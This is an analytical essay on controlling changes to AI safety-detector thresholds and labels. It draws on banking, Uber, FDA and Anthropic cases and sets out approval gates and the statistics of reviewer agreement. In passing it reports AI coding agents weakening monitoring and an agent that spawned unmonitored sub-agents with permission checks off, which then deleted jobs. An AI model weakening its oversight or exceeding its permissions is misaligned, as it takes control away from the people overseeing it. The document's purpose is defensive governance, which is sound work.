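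Regulators had trouble seeing any of this from outside. Japanese officials were judging Meta by searching its public ad library, so Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. But the search results were no longer a fair sample of how much fraud there was once Meta had deleted the scams those searches would find. A reference set would likewise lose its value if the shipping team knew which cases were in it. The public learned about the searches and the revenue cap only because Reuters obtained the documents.

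### A cap on staff or alerts

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. Software raises alerts about unusual transactions, and investigators decide which to report. The alert is roughly like a detector's flag, and the investigator's decision is roughly like the label.

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the country, limited how many alerts its investigators would see. The details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2018), which the bank's parent company accepted as true, and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In 2004 the bank started using software that scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. The vendor recommended a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of an alert for everything above a given level of risk. The bank chose 1,500 and, despite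 growing, had cut this to 500 by 2009. It also ran 22 rules that looked for specific warning signs, and capped the six that produced the most alerts.

With a fixed quota, the threshold is the score of the 500th-ranked transaction. If suspicious activity doubles, the threshold goes up and the number of alerts stays the same. The bank kept the quota so that it could employ fewer investigators. In 2012 it had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. In June 2013, wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of those customers.

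From at least 2007, U.S. Bank investigators checked what the bank's alerts were missing by examining a sample of transactions just below the alert threshold, which the bank would not otherwise have reviewed. By October 2009 they had tested 47 of these that year and reported 17 as suspicious, or 36%. (The bank's anti-money-laundering officer put it at 26% in a memo, apparently by mistake.) In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests gave average suspicious rates of 30% to 80% for the four rules tested. FinCEN puts the average for that year at 50%.

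Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had too few investigators to handle the extra alerts, so in April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The employee who wrote the official minutes left out this reason because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, could ask to read them. The employee wrote instead that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The colleague who had come up with this argument knew that, in a small sample, fewer than half had done so.

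A new anti-money-laundering officer then ordered an end to the monthly limit on scored alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to keep producing 500 alerts a month. The monthly total afterward ranged from 380 to 610. Anyone checking for a cap would have found none, even though the number of alerts was about the same.

The regulator had also been asking for an independent check of the software since 2008. As late as 2013, the employee who managed the software wrote the check and asked a colleague to acknowledge having read it, assuring the colleague that this was not "validating anything". The employee noted that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

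In early 2014 a new examiner at the regulator, who had once worked at the bank, found signs of the caps. The bank's new anti-money-laundering officer then told its new chief risk officer that the regulator had never known about them, although the compliance chief had claimed otherwise. When the bank later reanalyzed six months of transactions without the caps and with some other gaps closed, it generated 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, on transactions worth about $719 million.

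That is about one report for every 11 alerts, which gives the bank a partial defense. Most of the extra alerts would have been false alarms, and the bank would have had to pay people to read them. But it could have lowered the thresholds gradually, starting with the transactions where its own tests had found so much to report.

Prosecutors imposed a $528 million penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, and FinCEN added $70 million. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Most of the people who made the decisions in these cases paid nothing, so his fine was unusual.

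U.S. Bank had formally separated its duties. A compliance department ran the monitoring, and its head reported to the chief risk officer rather than to sales. The department still cut alerts to the number its staff could handle, without sales needing to ask. An AI company could give the detector owner full authority over the threshold and get the same result by paying for too few reviewers.

TD Bank's managers knew about another bank's February 2018 settlement, which closely matches TD's own case. TD's US compliance officer told an oversight committee that the other bank had stopped testing below its thresholds, whereas TD did a lot of this testing on all its detection rules. But TD had effectively stopped by then. Between 2018 and 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of about 40 rules, as it admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 *Statement of Facts* on its case.

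TD capped spending. Senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat from year to year, although profits rose by about 26% between 2018 and 2021. TD made few changes to its rules, and almost all of them intentionally reduced alerts. For transactions with high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would not increase the number of false positives. This ruled out most changes that would have raised recall, since these usually add some false positives.

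Some of TD's rules could barely work. Two of them covered Zelle, a payment service, and flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days, but TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days. Employees pointed out the gap, but managers put a project to fix it on hold because it wasn't a "regulatory need".

The people responsible for catching money laundering at TD had a personal interest in keeping costs down. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the global head of anti-money-laundering and the US compliance officer listed working within a flat budget as an accomplishment in their self-assessments. When a senior executive raised concerns about the backlog of alerts in 2019, the global head responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD has neither admitted nor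 denied that last detail.

Regulators, consultants and internal auditors had criticized TD's monitoring for more than a decade, and its boards had heard about some of the problems. TD made large investments only after the investigations behind the 2024 settlement had begun. FinCEN alone fined the bank a record $1.3 billion, for failures that included not reporting roughly $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

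### Tuning for a smoother product

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her previous movements. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

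The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, a feature it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake hard or swerve for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 meters in a second. The car began to slow down and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

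Action suppression didn't change what the detector flagged, only what happened after a flag. It also relied on an operator watching the road. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier, and the operator that night was looking at a phone. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Each decision made more sense if the other protections were working. The company had no separate safety division or dedicated safety manager to consider these decisions together.

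The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and traced both to a poor safety culture. It did not tie the delay to a sales target, so the crash is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than the Meta and bank cases. There was also a real safety reason to suppress false alarms, since sudden braking can cause crashes. Anthropic's biology update was meant to make the product smoother too, but the company announced the change and explained why. The public learned about Uber's delay only after a death and a federal investigation, and Uber removed it afterward.

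### What the cases share, and how often labels changed

At Facebook, Meta and both banks, employees had noticed the problem and often measured it. U.S. Bank's staff had years of test results, and Meta's knew which accounts were running banned ads. Both banks stopped the tests that would have shown the damage, and Meta cleaned up the searches that regulators relied on. So a company that wants to protect its detector also needs to protect whatever measures the detector's misses. In most cases, the problems became public only through leaks, prosecutors or new arrivals. Because something went wrong in all of these cases, we can't use them to estimate how often a veto or a cap does harm.

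There is much less evidence of altered labels than of altered thresholds, staffing or exemptions. The clearest examples, both from one employee's memo about political pressure, are the "False" rating that became "Not Eligible" and the repeat-offender marks that Facebook overturned. In the first, Facebook also exempted the video from checking, but it did not record the video's claim as true.

The closest commercial example is an alert at U.S. Bank. In April 2011, the software flagged cash withdrawals by the brother of Scott Tucker, who later went to prison for an illegal lending business that was one of the bank's two largest customers in Kansas City. An analyst sent questions to the local branch, where an employee was reluctant to ask the customer because of "the valuable relationship" and added, "I would hate to risk it." The analyst passed the questions to another division but, with a 30-day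 deadline approaching, closed the alert without a report before getting an answer. The U.S. Department of Justice does not say whether the branch's reluctance or the deadline led to the decision.

Reviewers can also label every case correctly under a definition that is too narrow. Police in Singapore once gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Changing the written definition would have altered far more labels than pressuring any one reviewer.

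None of these investigations or news reports found a company relabeling flagged cases for commercial reasons and then retraining a detector on the new labels. This may be partly because the banks' rules were not trained on investigators' decisions, so managers who wanted fewer alerts had to change the thresholds or caps. With a trained detector, they could get the same result by changing labels. Altered labels are also harder to spot afterward than a cap of 500 alerts written in a memo, because a wrong label looks like an ordinary judgment, as it did in the billing run. Companies may also rarely do this, but the public record has too little evidence to tell.

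But caps can change labels without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose a bank trained a new detector on its old records and labeled every alert that had not led to a report as harmless. Nearly all of the 57,000 customers in U.S. Bank's June 2013 wire alerts would then have been labeled harmless, although nobody had looked at them.

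## Who must approve a change to the detector's boundary

Because altered labels are so hard to spot afterward, a company that wants to control its detector's boundary has to review changes before they take effect. It can do this with an approval gate, a fixed procedure that applies to every boundary change and ends in a sign-off. The gate described here is for the invented company with the coding agent, but it borrows from banks, medical device makers and AI companies.

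### What counts as a boundary change

The company defines a boundary change by its effect. Anyone whose change would make the detector pass a run it would previously have flagged, or flag one it would previously have passed, needs approval first. This includes new thresholds. A reviewer can correct a single label the same day without approval, but a batch of new labels needs approval before it goes into training or the reference set.

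Edits to a written definition are easy to overlook because they can look like tidying up, but with some detectors they take effect at once. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read the written rules each time they classify a text, so anyone who rewrites a sentence may move the boundary without retraining the model. OpenAI tests these models by giving them several sets of rules together, and counts an answer as right only if it matches the settled labels under every set.

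In 2026, Anthropic changed a different kind of definition, one of the thresholds it uses to judge how dangerous its models are. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

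In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, since rules that nobody could ever loosen would have to be lax from the start. But he thinks the bar should be much higher when an event is about to trip the rule. The invented company handles this by judging every run under the definition in force on the day it happened, so loosening the definition later can't clear the billing run.

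An exemption can move the boundary a long way for some customers without changing the detector. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an exemption that lets customers with a legitimate need use models without the classifiers that block help with weapons. Staff first check by hand that the organization is genuine, follows Anthropic's rules and protects its systems.

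The company also includes in the detector's boundary any filter that discards flags before a person reads them. Anthropic has one in the system that monitors its staff's use of AI. The filter removes common false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that it cuts false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. A detector could keep excellent recall even if such a filter discarded most of what it caught.

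AI coding agents at OpenAI have weakened monitoring while making ordinary code changes, so the approval requirement has to cover changes written by AI as well as by people.

### What the request contains

Anyone at the company can ask for a boundary change, including the shipping team, which will often be the first to know that the detector needs one. The request contains either the exact edit to the definition, threshold or exemption list, or a list of the relabeled runs with each reviewer's reason. It covers only one change, because a small harmful change bundled with a large harmless one would be hard to find in a sample.

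Before anyone runs a test, the requester also predicts which flags will disappear and how many of them were correct. For change A, which gives the detector access to customers' permission settings, the requester would predict the loss of 5,890 flags, all on runs that the customer had permitted in advance. For change B, the requester would have to explain that the same number will disappear because the agent often logs in with passwords it finds and customers rarely object. This explanation makes it clear that change B redefines harm, so the company can debate the new definition.

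The company won't accept a shortage of reviewers as a reason for a change. In December 2015, New York's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, proposed a similar rule for banks. Its draft regulation, Part 504, would have forbidden them to alter their transaction monitoring to avoid filing suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the resources to review the alerts. U.S. Bank's monthly quota was very close to what the draft would have forbidden.

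The final rule, which the Department adopted in June 2016, dropped the ban. It instead requires banks to document any part of their monitoring that needs material improvement, along with their plans to fix it. Banks must still control, report and audit changes to their monitoring, and test the monitoring before and after putting it into use. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify that the bank complies.

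A reasonable objection to a flat ban is that most good changes to a detector also reduce alerts, so a regulator would have to prove why a bank made one. A company's own approval gate, however, can refuse a request that gives no acceptable reason, without proving motive. The tests matter more than the form, because the gate will still approve a request whose author has thought of a better reason to give, as U.S. Bank's staff did when they wrote their minutes.

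### Testing changes A and B

The company starts with the reference set. Suppose it holds 500 harmful runs, and found-password logins are as common among them as in real traffic. The old detector catches about 450 of the 500 and the detector retrained under change B catches about 350, so the request fails at this step. But reference sets go out of date. If the company had collected this one before its agent started looking for passwords, the two detectors might have scored the same.

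Anthropic made a comparison like this before it deployed its weapons classifiers in 2025. On a fixed set of attacks collected from outside testers, the version due for release scored 98.3%, against 93.1% for the previous system. Some of the company's other evidence came from earlier classifiers, and it acknowledged that the ones it was about to deploy might be less robust because they were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives. For this reason, the invented company tests the exact version that will go live.

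The most important test examines the runs on which the old and new detectors differ. To find them, the company replays last month's 1,000,000 runs through both. For either change, the detectors differ on 5,890 runs, all of which the old one flagged and the new one passes. Reviewers read a random 200 of these, without knowing who asked for the change, and apply the old written definition.

| What the reviewers read | Harmful runs expected under change A | Harmful runs expected under change B |
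|---|---|---|
| 200 runs from the disagreement set | 0 | about 14 |
| 200 runs from everything the new detector passes | less than 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Under change B, 400 of the 5,890 runs are harmful, or 6.8%. The chance that a random sample of 200 of these runs would contain no harmful ones is less than one in a million. Reviewers would have to read about 1,660 randomly chosen passed runs to expect to find one harmful run.

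If 1.5% of the runs in the disagreement set were harmful, a sample of 200 would still contain no harmful runs about one time in 20. So at the usual 95% confidence, finding none in 200 rules out only shares above about 1.5%. That share would be 88 harmful runs, and no longer catching 88 of the month's 2,000 harmful runs would lower recall by 4.4 percentage points.

The number of runs to read therefore depends on how much recall the company is willing to lose, which it should decide before anyone sees the results. If it wants to be confident that recall has fallen by less than one point, or 20 runs, reviewers need to read about 820 runs and find nothing. At five minutes a run, that takes about 68 hours, compared with 17 hours for 200 runs and 490 for the whole set. This is a reasonable amount of work for a change that affects every customer.

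In practice the answer will often be less clear. Two harmful runs in 200 would suggest about 59 in the whole set, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 210, so the company would have to read more runs before deciding. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless runs harmful, they will find about two "harmful" runs in a sample from change A, so the company needs to check each one again to avoid rejecting a good request.

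Another advantage of Change A is that the company can check it without relying on anyone's judgment. It can search its records to confirm that the customer had saved a matching permission before each of the 5,890 runs began. Change B depends on what customers would probably have said, which the company has no records to confirm.

Small losses can also add up across approved changes. If the company made five changes in a year and each lost 80 harmful runs, recall would drop by 20 points, though each disagreement sample might easily have contained none of the lost runs. To catch this, the company also compares each new detector with the one it ran a year earlier. The disagreement set for that comparison would contain all 400 lost runs.

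The replay can't show how the policy will respond to the new boundary, so the company keeps the old detector running silently and repeats the test a month after release. Suppose the agent has since shifted another 700 harmful runs to using passwords it finds, and the old detector would flag all of them. The disagreement set would grow to 6,590 runs, 1,100 of them harmful, and a sample of 200 would contain about 33 harmful runs. A company that tested only before release would still be relying on the earlier figure.

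### Who signs and who may not

A change to the detector's boundary needs signatures from the detector owner and from a validator who neither built the new detector nor asked for it. The owner's signature isn't enough by itself because the owner may also have a reason to limit alerts. U.S. Bank's compliance department, for example, kept its alerts down to match its staffing. The AI company's release system won't load a detector without both signatures.

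Members of the shipping team may not approve a boundary change. The same applies to reviewers the team has lent to the queue and to anyone whose bonus depends on the release date or the flag rate. The team can see the request, submit evidence and comment in writing. It gets a decision within ten working days, so the detector owner can't block a change by ignoring it.

US bank regulators have long asked for something similar. In its 2011 guidance SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve wrote that the staff who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it. They should also have no "stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". These criteria would exclude the shipping team, and arguably a detector owner who had just spent three months on the new version.

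On April 17, 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise, the independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organization to get a model changed. They also warn about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators, but now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organizes its risk management.

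The invented company keeps the older rule that the validator must not work for the person who wants the change, because an outsider can check this in an afternoon, while judging the rigor of a review takes weeks and considerable expertise. The rule doesn't guarantee a rigorous review, as U.S. Bank's compliance department showed.

The new guidance also has less legal force. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it were law. Under the new version, regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so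 it probably wouldn't cover a bank's language-model detector or the coding agent. The regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use such systems.

The regulators still want to hear from people in the shipping team's position. They note that managers affected by a model's results may question its methods, especially when the results are unexpected, and that such questioning improves the model. The invented company's arrangement is consistent with this, because the shipping team can argue for a change but someone else decides whether to make it.

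### Advance approval, emergencies and rollback

An approval step that takes two weeks for every change will make people look for ways around it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had this problem with medical devices that use AI, because manufacturers want to retrain them often and a significant change can require a new application. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorize a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which covers future changes to the device.

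In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that describes the changes they expect to make to a device, explains how they will develop and test those changes, and assesses the benefits and risks. The testing section includes the results a new version must achieve. If a retrained device achieves them, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

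The invented company could approve changes like A this way. The plan might let the detector owner add new kinds of customer permission whenever recall on the reference set holds steady and a search of the records confirms every lost flag. Change B could never qualify, because it alters the definition. The company lacks one advantage of the FDA's process, in which the manufacturer can't approve its own plan.

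Some changes can't wait for approval. The on-call engineer may need to tighten the boundary the same night if a new attack gets past the detector, or loosen it if a fault makes the detector block every customer. Similarly, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may have to use a model before validating it in urgent cases, and suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime.

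Even an urgent change usually leaves time for the automatic tests. When Anthropic tried retraining its classifiers against new attacks, building a new version took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The retraining also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. An emergency change that makes the detector stricter therefore needs review afterward as much as one that makes it looser.

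In the invented company, one authorized person can approve an emergency change. The change expires after 72 hours if it loosens the boundary and after 14 days if it tightens it. The system then returns to the last version with two signatures. Anyone who wants to keep the change must put it through the gate, and nobody can renew it by approving the same emergency again. While a loosened boundary is in force, the old detector keeps recording what it would have flagged.

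Rolling back a change means restoring the old labels as well as the old detector. If the relabeled runs stay in the training data, the next retraining will bring change B back. So the company saves the detector, threshold, written definition, labels and exemptions together for each approved version, and restores all of them in a rollback. Reviewers can add a new label to a run but can't erase the earlier one. Whoever requests the change also states in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as more than five harmful runs in the sample taken a month after release. After a rollback, the company runs the restored detector over everything that passed while the change was in effect and tells the customers whose data the agent misused.

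A policy that has adapted to the looser boundary may keep behaving the same way after the company restores the old one. The flag rate will then jump, and the shipping team will probably blame the rollback. If the company trained the policy while the boundary was looser, it may also have to undo some of that training. Anthropic undid some of Fable 5's training after a faulty dataset taught an early version to misbehave when it should only have learned to report misbehavior. Fixing the fault largely corrected the problem, according to Mowshowitz's account, but the company still restarted training from a point before it had used the dataset.

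### The Claude Fable 5 classifier

Anthropic's biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which at first blocked almost all biology, are the best public example of a large change to a safety detector's boundary. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

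The hurry to ship thus produced too many flags at first, the opposite of what happened at the banks. Anthropic let biology users be flagged too often so that everyone else could have Fable 5 sooner. This was defensible given how bad the effects of too few flags could be, but such a strict detector was bound to draw complaints and pressure to loosen it.

The hidden safeguard on AI-development requests caused more trouble in June. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work". Anthropic apologized and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

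*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which was again about speed. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives. The same hurry therefore led to a broad, visible detector in biology and a narrow, hidden one in AI development. Anthropic justified hiding the second detector partly by its low false positive rate, which customers would have had little chance to dispute while they couldn't see the flags.

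On August 7, Anthropic announced its new biology classifier, which cut fallbacks by about 85%. Staff had spent several weeks on its rules and written detailed exceptions for harmless uses. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so professional biologists have to wait for a separate form of access.

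Several parts of Anthropic's process would satisfy the invented company's gate. Anthropic changed the written rules first and derived the labels from them, so the new boundary came from a decision made openly. It also consulted internal and outside experts, tested the result and told the public.

The announcement leaves out recall and doesn't identify who approved the change. Anthropic doesn't say whether experts objected, or whether an objection could have stopped the release. Either change A or change B could produce an 85% drop in fallbacks. The requests that no longer fall back are mostly a disagreement set, so Anthropic could randomly sample them and publish how many were dual-use or worse. Outsiders would learn much more from that than from the 85% figure.

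Anthropic has published such figures before, reporting in 2025 that its weapons classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in one public test of hazardous knowledge, 72.3% in a virology test and 100% in an internal trial. It said it hadn't aimed for 100% on the public tests because they leave out the most dangerous questions. In its safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI defines recall as the share of rule-breaking images that at least one of its two safety layers catches. An AI grader decides which images break the rules by taking the consensus of ten judgments, so the reliability of the recall figure depends on the grader, but OpenAI can still use it to compare versions.

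Some details may need to stay private, since a precise account of what gets past the detector could help an attacker. But publishing a single recall figure from an undisclosed test, or the job title of the person who approved the change, would reveal very little.

### The exemption that covered 50,000 people

Anthropic's largest known boundary change of the past two years came from a setting that applied to the wrong traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

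The cause, according to The Next Web, was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

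When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 more came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to try harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help. That's plausible, but the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the period, so short conversations don't rule out repeated contact. The review also depends on Sonnet 5's recall. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed could test that.

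The company was more worried about what else it might have missed. It wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low. Its report from that month hadn't treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic already had procedures that might have caught this gap. In May 2025, the month the gap began, Anthropic said it would keep an inventory of where its models were running and test whether its safeguards worked consistently across products. The Responsible Scaling Officer would consider the safeguards before a model went onto a new kind of product, and would correct any significant problem within 30 days of learning of it. But the 30 days started only once someone noticed the problem, and the flag had switched off records that would have helped them notice it.

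To pass the invented company's gate, an exemption from blocking would have to meet three conditions. The detector would keep running silently and logging its flags. The exemption would name the group it covered and the expected number of users, with an alarm if traffic went far beyond that. Traffic from 50,000 outside contractors would have exceeded any limit meant for internal staff. The exemption would also expire after 90 days unless two people signed again. Each week, the company also sends a few known harmful test requests through every product, including the exempt ones, and checks that the flags arrive, which would have exposed Anthropic's gap within days.

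Old exemptions can also spread without anyone asking for them. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes another incident from the same report. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and these weren't monitored either. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

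## How disputed labels are decided

Every test at the approval gate depends on reviewers who read runs and label them harmful or harmless. If the shipping team can influence those reviewers, the labeled samples will support whatever change the team wants. The invented company therefore controls what its reviewers know, which runs they see and how it counts their answers.

### One contested run

The shipping team says the insurance engineer's billing run was harmless and asks for a new label. A clerk who works for the detector owner but never labels anything prepares a file with the engineer's request, the agent's commands, the customer's permission settings as they stood before the run and the written definition in force that day. The clerk leaves out the customer's name, the product and release, the detector's score, the current label and any sign of a complaint. A reviewer who doesn't know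 whether the detector flagged the run can't tell which answer would lower the flag rate.

When somebody disputes a label, two reviewers read the file separately. Each chooses a label and cites the evidence for it, such as the setting that allowed the login. If they disagree, a third person reads the file without seeing their answers, and the majority decides. If the file contains no permission, the run stays labeled harmful.

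Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, examined how much adding reviewers reduces errors and found little benefit in going beyond three. Suppose each reviewer wrongly labels 10% of harmless runs as harmful. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three mislabels only 2.8% of harmless runs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), because at least two reviewers must be wrong about the same run. If all three always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%.

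### A batch of contested runs

Suppose the shipping team disputes 300 flagged runs. The clerk adds 300 runs that the detector passed before sending them all to reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers would know that the detector had flagged every run, and their answers could only remove harmful labels. The clerk picks passed runs that resemble the disputed ones, such as logins that follow an access error, and runs that scored just below the threshold. Randomly chosen passed runs would be too easy to spot because almost all of them are dull and harmless. If reviewers call 240 of the disputed runs harmless and 12 of the passed runs harmful, the company changes all 252 labels.

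Clinical trials often use the one-way version, in which a local doctor reports suspected events and a central panel rechecks only those. Kahan and colleagues advise against this design unless the doctors refer almost anything remotely suspicious. An event counts only if both the doctor and the panel recognize it, so if each independently misses 10% of real events, together they miss 19%.

The clerk also adds 100 runs to the batch whose answers the company already knows, half of them harmful. Some come from customers who confirmed in writing what they had allowed, and others from test accounts where staff set the permissions. Suppose one reviewer labels 6 of the 50 known harmful runs harmless and 2 of the 50 known harmless runs harmful. This suggests that the reviewer leans toward "harmless", but a gap that small could easily be chance. If the same rates held over five batches, the reviewer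 would make 30 mistakes in one direction and 10 in the other, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The company needs these error rates even if its reviewers are perfectly fair, because honest mistakes also make differences look smaller. Suppose the company compares how often two versions of its agent cause harm in a difficult test. In Kahan and colleagues' formula, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With the error rates above, 12% and 4%, a true difference of 20 percentage points would be measured as 16.8.

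The batch has 700 runs, and two people read each one. If a third person has to read 10% of them, that makes 1,470 readings, or about 120 hours at five minutes each. That is a lot of time for 300 disputed labels, though the company can reuse what it learns about its reviewers' errors.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The two separate answers for each run also show how consistently reviewers apply the definition. The simplest measure is the share of runs on which they agree, but two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

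*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Kappa is 1 if two reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Here are two pairs of reviewers who each label 200 runs:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 20 | 0 |
| Only one reviewer says harmful | 10 each way | 10 each way |
| Both say harmless | 160 | 180 |
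| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | −0.05 |

In the first pair, each reviewer calls 15% of runs harmful. By chance, they would both say "harmful" 2.25% of the time (0.15²) and both say "harmless" 72.25% of the time (0.85²), for a total chance agreement of 74.5%. In the second pair, the reviewers never both call the same run harmful, though their raw agreement is just as high.

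A low kappa on one kind of run, such as logins with a found password, usually means the definition is unclear. The company should then clarify the definition through the approval gate instead of settling the labels on hundreds of runs by majority vote.

A high kappa is harder to interpret, because two reviewers with the same wrong idea of "authorized" can score 1. Only the seeded runs can show whether reviewers who agree are also right. Kahan and colleagues also use kappa to measure how closely reviewers' answers move together, and in their analysis a third reviewer helps less as kappa rises.

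### Barr Laboratories and the failing batch

Drug makers have argued over a similar problem for decades. When a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of pills and the result is "out of specification", meaning outside the permitted range, the batch may be bad or the analyst may have made a mistake. The manufacturer loses money if it throws the batch away, so it has a reason to blame the analyst.

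Barr Laboratories used to ignore a failing result if a retest passed. FDA inspectors repeatedly criticized its practices, and in 1992 the government sued the company. Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled on the case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc.*, in February 1993.

Wolin judged a failing result by its cause, rejecting the extreme positions both sides had taken. The government had argued that a single failing result should fail a batch unless the company could invalidate it, while Barr had argued that a batch hadn't failed until further tests confirmed it. Under Wolin's approach, a laboratory mistake does not count against the batch, but a factory worker's mistake or a flaw in the manufacturing process does. The company must therefore look for the cause before it retests and write down what it finds, even if it can't always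 identify the analyst's error.

By the time of the hearing, Barr had started investigating failed tests before retesting. If the investigation found nothing, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both got passing results, Barr averaged all three and released the batch if the average passed. With a permitted range of 90% to 110% of the labeled strength, results of 89, 91 and 91 would have been enough. Wolin rejected this rule, which Barr said other companies also used. He ruled that two passes out of three could not justify a release, and that the number of retests should depend on the history of the product and the batch. An FDA inspector had testified that five passes out of six wouldn't be enough either, but that seven out of eight might be.

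Barr also could not keep testing until it got the answer it wanted. Wolin required a stopping point set in advance and allowed a new sample only with evidence that the first was unrepresentative. In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets had only 64.8% of the labeled codeine. Barr tested 50 more, which all passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered a recall because nothing suggested that the first ten were unrepresentative.

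Wolin ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches the government had asked about. One of the other three had failed two kinds of test, but Barr had investigated both problems thoroughly and based its decision on all the data. Wolin also stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until it had shown that its manufacturing processes worked. He had little confidence in the company's choice of an employee with no scientific training to sign off on investigations. An AI company faces a similar risk, because a reviewer with no stake in a disputed label may also know too little to decide it well.

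### When a failing result may be set aside

The FDA's current guidance is *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). It isn't binding, but it explains how the FDA thinks companies can comply with binding regulations.

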